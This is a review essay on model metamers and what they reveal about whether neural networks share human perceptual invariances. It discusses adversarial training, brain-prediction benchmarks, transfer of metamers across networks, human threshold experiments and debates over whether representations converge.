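Recent studies have used other methods to look for differences between images that robust networks don't respond to. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) searched for images that keep the response of one output unit, such as the one for "cup", as steady as possible while differing as much as possible from a reference image at an earlier stage. A metamer search instead matches a whole stage and doesn't try to make the image different. Twenty-five people classified the images from the 2025 study into 12 categories.

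People recognized images from an adversarially trained ResNet50 more often than those from a standard-trained one, in line with Feather's results. But this advantage shrank when the search maximized differences at deeper stages, because the adversarially trained network's images became less recognizable and the standard-trained network's images became more recognizable.

That network was trained with an L2 limit. Tausani and colleagues found no such decline for a ResNet50 trained with an L∞ limit, but they tested recognizability with other networks rather than people. The kind of perturbation used in training may therefore matter as well as the degree of robustness. All the images came from a generator trained on natural pictures, which probably made them more recognizable than an unrestricted search would have.

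Vision transformers are another case where robustness does not predict recognizability. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, metamers matched to several robust transformers at once looked natural but scored low on recognizability, while those matched to several robust convolutional networks scored well. These scores also came from networks rather than people.

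Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) most directly challenge the weak correlation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90 percent confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and changing it until the network reached that confidence. They then estimated the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways its images vary.

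For a standard-trained network on small color photographs, the sets had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions. Natural photographs of a single class had about 10. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions passes close to almost every image, so a small change is enough to move a picture of a dog into the set for "cat". If so, more robust networks should accept a narrower range of images, and across 18 networks they did. In the most robust ones, the average dimension fell to about 250.

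Recognizable images appeared only near that end of the range. Samples from a network that kept 43 percent accuracy under attack looked like noise. Samples from one that kept 71 percent included a recognizable horse, dog and deer, all from classes whose sets had unusually few dimensions. Even the most robust networks produced mostly unrecognizable samples.

More robust networks may therefore have more human-like invariances when the range of robustness is wide enough, even if robustness predicts little among the networks Feather's team compared. But Salvatore and colleagues required only a confident label, whereas a metamer must reproduce the activations of a particular image. They also judged their samples by eye instead of running a recognition experiment. And robustness doesn't logically require a model to accept only a narrow set of stimuli. Model A accepts every stimulus with a positive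 a, whatever the noise, yet small changes in the noise can't fool it.

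## What metamers say about claims of human-like representation

Researchers who call a neural network brain-like usually mean that its activations predict how a brain responds to natural images or sounds. Feather's team checked whether the networks that best predict brain responses also have the most recognizable metamers.

### Predicting brain responses

For hearing, Feather and colleagues used existing brain scans of eight people who had listened to 165 two-second sounds, including speech, music, animal calls and machines. The team ran the same sounds through each network and averaged every unit's activation over time. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, they then looked for the weights w that best turn activations into the measured response, by minimizing

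‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here y lists the voxel's responses, and X has one row per sound and one column per unit. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, a stage with thousands of units could fit any set of responses perfectly, whether or not it resembled the brain. The team fitted the weights on 83 of the sounds and used them to predict the responses to the other 82. The score is the squared correlation between predicted and measured responses, corrected for noise in the scans.

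For vision, the team used Brain-Score, a public platform that mostly applies the same kind of regression to recordings from four areas of the macaque brain: V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which lies at the end of the pathway for recognizing objects. For both vision and hearing, the researchers took the stage of each network that best predicted brain responses and compared its score with how often people recognized metamers from that stage.

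The two measures had little to do with each other. Across 26 image networks, the correlations for V4 and IT were modest, and none of the four areas showed a significant correlation after correction for the number of tests. Measurement noise doesn't explain this, since it would have allowed a correlation of about 0.92 for IT. Across 17 auditory networks, the correlation was −0.06 for the whole auditory cortex. It was 0.58 in regions that respond selectively to speech, which was not significant after correction (P = 0.08), but with so few networks, a real relationship there remains possible. The image networks had similar brain scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect but also means that the scores barely distinguish networks whose metamers differ greatly.

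The regression may explain why a network can predict brain responses well and still fail the metamer test. A metamer and its reference stimulus produce nearly the same activations, so their rows in X and their predicted responses are nearly the same too. If a patch of noise is a metamer of a bear, the predicted brain activity is nearly the same for both. People see no bear in the noise, so the prediction is probably wrong for any brain area they rely on to recognize objects. The benchmarks can't reveal this error because they don't include recorded responses to the metamers.

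In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter standard. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if its behavior is indistinguishable from a person's. The new version also requires the machine's internal representations to differ from a brain's by no more than one brain differs from another. Researchers choose a measure of distance and compute it for every pair of animals or people, then for the model paired with each of them. The model passes if a statistical test finds no systematic difference between the two sets of distances.

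By this standard, models nearly pass some familiar benchmarks. They reach about 90 percent of the agreement between individuals on common datasets from macaque IT and on human brain scans for natural images, but they fall well short in auditory cortex and in a frontal area of the monkey brain. Feather, Khosla and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also pass because the data are too few or too noisy to reveal a difference, so they recommend richer datasets and several measures. They also require human-like behavior, and they count the metamer experiments among the evidence that current models don't yet behave as people do.

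### Showing one network's metamers to another

The invariance behind an unrecognizable metamer might be one that networks in general learn but people lack, perhaps because the task rewards it, or it might be peculiar to that one network. To find out which, Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to all the other networks for the same sense and averaged how often those networks assigned the right label.

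Other networks generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from standard-trained and self-supervised ResNet50s. If all the networks had ignored the same differences, they would have labeled the noise "bear" as the original network did. Metamers from standard-trained speech networks transferred somewhat better, perhaps because every speech network began with the same simulation of the inner ear.

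How well other networks recognized a stage's metamers closely tracked how well people did, across 219 stages of image networks and 144 stages of auditory networks. Some of this agreement is expected because early-stage metamers are near copies of the originals and most late-stage ones look like noise. But the agreement also held when the team compared different versions of one architecture. Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable to both people and other networks.

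This is why the researchers think that adversarial training removes some idiosyncratic invariances rather than replacing them with new ones equally peculiar to the network. If it had replaced them, other networks would have recognized the new metamers no better than the old ones.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI safety research that tries to explain how a model works internally. They argue that a mechanism should replicate across individuals, because otherwise the observation may be spurious and idiosyncratic.

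### Matching several networks at once

If metamers are hard to recognize because each network has idiosyncratic invariances, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognize, since the search can exploit only the invariances they share. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* tested this idea. The search cycled through a group of networks, taking ten steps toward matching each one before moving to the next. One group contained four convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and another contained four transformers, which relate distant parts of the image to each other from the start. Other groups contained adversarially robust versions of both kinds.

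Both groups of convolutional networks produced recognizable metamers, even when the search matched stages 80 percent of the way through the networks. On average, the judging networks gave 42 percent of late-stage metamers the intended label, compared with less than 20 percent in most earlier experiments. The robust transformers' metamers looked natural but scored poorly. The researchers suggest this may be because transformers preserve the overall look of an image but lose details that convolutional networks need.

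The researchers justify using networks instead of people as judges by noting that the two agreed closely in the 2023 study, but that agreement was on metamers matched to one network at a time. Images made to satisfy several networks may exploit faults that networks share and people don't. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, so such faults do exist. Networks could also fail to recognize images that people can. The researchers note that slight changes easily mislead networks, so people might recognize the robust transformers' metamers perfectly well.

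The result fits the idea that idiosyncratic invariances make metamers unrecognizable, but no single network becomes more human-like. As with smoothing, each network still has its noisy metamers, and the search only avoids those that the other networks reject.

### Could people have idiosyncratic invariances too?

Every recognition system, including each human brain, may have its own invariances. Some patch of noise might look like a bear to one person and to nobody else. People would never discover this in ordinary life, because the chance of coming across the right patch is negligible. If people did have such invariances, unrecognizable metamers would show only that any two recognition systems differ, not that machines differ from people in particular.

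One objection is that brains may have idiosyncratic invariances too. Nobody can test this by running the metamer search on a brain, because the search requires the activations of every unit and the gradient at every step. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing both made networks less idiosyncratic, so a recognition system can evidently have fewer of these invariances. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because brains may still have a fault that training can reduce in networks.

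*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing people directly, because it lets viewers' answers guide the search for human metamers. The researchers used an adversarially trained ResNet50 to choose ways of altering a photograph. For each of three layers, they computed which filters tend to be active together and extracted three independent patterns of variation. In each trial, a viewer saw the original and an altered version, in either order, to the side of the center of gaze, then saw one of the two again and said which it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next alteration smaller and one mistake made it larger, so the procedure settles near the largest change that a person can't reliably see.

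The eight participants agreed fairly well. For each layer and position in the visual field, the standard deviation of their thresholds was about 10 to 20 percent of the average. These figures average over the patterns, so viewers may have differed more on any one of them. The method also explores only small changes to a photograph, along directions that a network supplies. It couldn't find a patch of noise, far from the original photograph, that only one viewer sees as a bear, so the objection remains open.

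Kamao and colleagues also found that people were least sensitive to changes based on the network's first layer. Four measures of image difference gave the same ordering, so the result doesn't depend on how the team scaled each layer. The researchers conclude that early processing in the network is less human-like than late processing. In the metamer experiments the late stages fail, but the findings don't necessarily conflict. *MAME* tests for the reverse fault, a response to changes that people miss, and a network may well have that fault in its early layers and unrecognizable metamers in its late ones.

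*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026) starts from where people look in a scene and combines sharp detail at those points with a coarse impression of the rest. This approach also relies on a model to generate the images and doesn't measure what a brain discards.

### Uneven sampling and untangled representations

The metamer search samples only a few of a network's metamers, and may sample them unevenly. In *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, Broderick and colleagues (2023) warn that the way researchers generate metamers can strongly influence an experiment's result. They generated metamers for two models of early vision from 20 photographs and varied the images from which the search began.

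Uneven sampling mainly affects how networks rank against each other, since a network with human invariances has no unrecognizable metamers to find. If people recognize 30 percent of one network's metamers and 40 percent of another's, the search may have found invariances that humans don't share less often in the second network. Uneven sampling could more easily explain a small difference between two architectures than the large, repeated benefit of adversarial training.

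A deeper objection is that the brain may not make different inputs identical at all. It could keep both the word and the speaker's identity but represent them along separate directions, so that a later step can read off the word without being affected by the voice. Suppose a stage represents a sound as (w, s), where w stands for the word and s for the speaker. A decision based only on w doesn't depend on the speaker, but the stage still keeps s, so two speakers saying the same word are not metamers there. Feather and colleagues call this untangling and raise it as a possible explanation of their results.

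If they are right, the gap between networks and people is real, and it arises because networks discard information that brains keep and untangle. Training on several tasks might help, since a network that must name both the word and the speaker has to keep information about both. Researchers can also measure discarding and untangling separately. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, a study of primate vision, did so by independently varying an object's identity and pose, the background, the lighting and the viewpoint. A stage is invariant to pose if its activations barely change when the object turns. It factorizes pose if its activations do change, but in directions that don't interfere with information about identity.

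### Stimuli far from natural ones

Late-stage metamers often look or sound unlike anything in the world. Networks often agree with people on natural stimuli, and those trained to recognize objects or speech, locate sounds or judge pitch reproduce many patterns of human judgment in conventional experiments. One could therefore argue that metamers expose failures on inputs that neither people nor networks ever need to handle.

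Feather and colleagues accept part of this objection. Modern networks have so many adjustable weights that very different functions fit the same training data, so it's no surprise that these functions agree on natural inputs and differ elsewhere. The objection is a good defense of the claim that a network predicts how people label ordinary photographs, but not of the stronger claim that the network works as human vision does, because that claim also covers how people respond to unusual images.

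Natural images are also poor at telling rival models apart. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, addressed this by generating images on which two networks disagree. To make one network see a 7 and another a 3, they adjusted an image x to increase

min{ p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x) }

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities the two networks assign. The smaller value is large only if both networks are confident in their different answers. At least one of them must then disagree with people, whatever people see.

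Thirty people judged 720 such images, along with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. When both networks had learned only to assign labels, people usually saw nothing recognizable in the images, even though each network confidently classified them as digits. Training one network on many images that weren't digits didn't fix this. A generative model, which had learned what images of each digit look like, best predicted human judgments. On small color photographs, a hybrid of a generative model and a label-assigning network did best. No model fully explained people's answers. Feather and colleagues also expect generative models to have more recognizable metamers, but in 2023 they knew of no way to build one that recognized things as well as people do.

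Unnatural stimuli also matter in practice. In her interview with Carnegie Mellon University, Feather describes using models of hearing to design hearing aids and cochlear implants that bring an impaired listener's neural responses closer to healthy ones. An algorithm that adjusts sound until a model's activations match a target works much like a metamer search. If the model has idiosyncratic invariances, the algorithm could reach the target with a sound that no listener would understand.

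### Newer models

No one appears to have published a metamer test of the leading vision-language or audio models of 2025 and 2026 with human participants. The 2023 results therefore don't establish whether those models have human-like invariances. Even the networks in that study that were trained on the largest datasets were much smaller than current models, and most did a single task.

One obstacle is that the search needs a model's weights and internal activations, which companies keep private for many of their strongest models. Outside researchers could still run it on models with public weights. Feather says her lab is extending the metamer framework to how people categorize sound events, a broader task than identifying words.

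In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to networks that process graphs, such as papers linked by citations. They show that if a node has d features and the network responds to r independent directions of change, small changes in the remaining d − r directions make no difference to the network's response. The same subtraction gives 31 − 3 = 28 for color vision. They found extreme invariance in several standard designs. But the study provides little evidence about human perception, because they measured invariance with mathematical similarity scores and people don't naturally recognize a table of citations.

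*Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (2026) tests whether the distances between voices in more than 40 large speech models follow people's ratings of how alike the speakers sound. A model could do well on this test and still represent some noise exactly like a voice, so it can't replace a metamer test.

### Claims that models are converging

The Platonic representation hypothesis, a bolder claim that Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, has become popular. It holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain.

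Others dispute how much of the similarity is real. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out two ways larger networks can look more alike by chance. The chance level of some common similarity scores grows with d/n, where d is the number of activations per input and n is the number of inputs, so wider networks score higher even if they are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

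To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which representation belonged to which input and recomputed the scores, again choosing the best pair. After this correction, the trend toward global similarity largely disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbors, but not in how far apart they were. The chance level for matching neighbors is only k/(n − 1), or about 1 percent for 10 neighbors among 1,000 inputs, and doesn't depend on the network's width.

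*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting for the choice of the best layer can itself remove the trend, which leaves global convergence an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on one global measure, while trained ones scored 0.612. Some of the similarity between models therefore comes from their shared architecture rather than from anything they learned about the world.

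Networks could converge with each other without converging with people. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), if brains share the same representation, the hypothesis predicts that larger models, and those trained on more tasks or on several kinds of input, should match brain data better. Feather, Khosla and colleagues note that training on more data has brought models' behavior closer to people's but doesn't seem to be enough to match neural responses. They also argue that the best representation depends on a system's constraints, which are very different for brains and computers.

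Metamers add a more basic reason for caution. Two networks could represent every natural photograph identically even if only one of them gave a patch of noise the same representation as a photograph of a bear. A similarity score computed from natural photographs would not distinguish the networks, because the comparison doesn't include the noise. Such scores can also miss differences in how networks respond to small changes in a single photograph, which principal distortions reveal.

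This happened in the transfer experiment, where the networks mostly agreed about natural photographs but failed to recognize each other's late-stage metamers. Those networks may have been too small to converge in Huh and colleagues' sense. The experiment also offers some support for a link between convergence and human-likeness, since the networks that shared more invariances with other networks also shared more with people. If large models are converging in their invariances, and not only in how they arrange natural inputs, they should recognize one another's metamers much better than the 2023 networks did.
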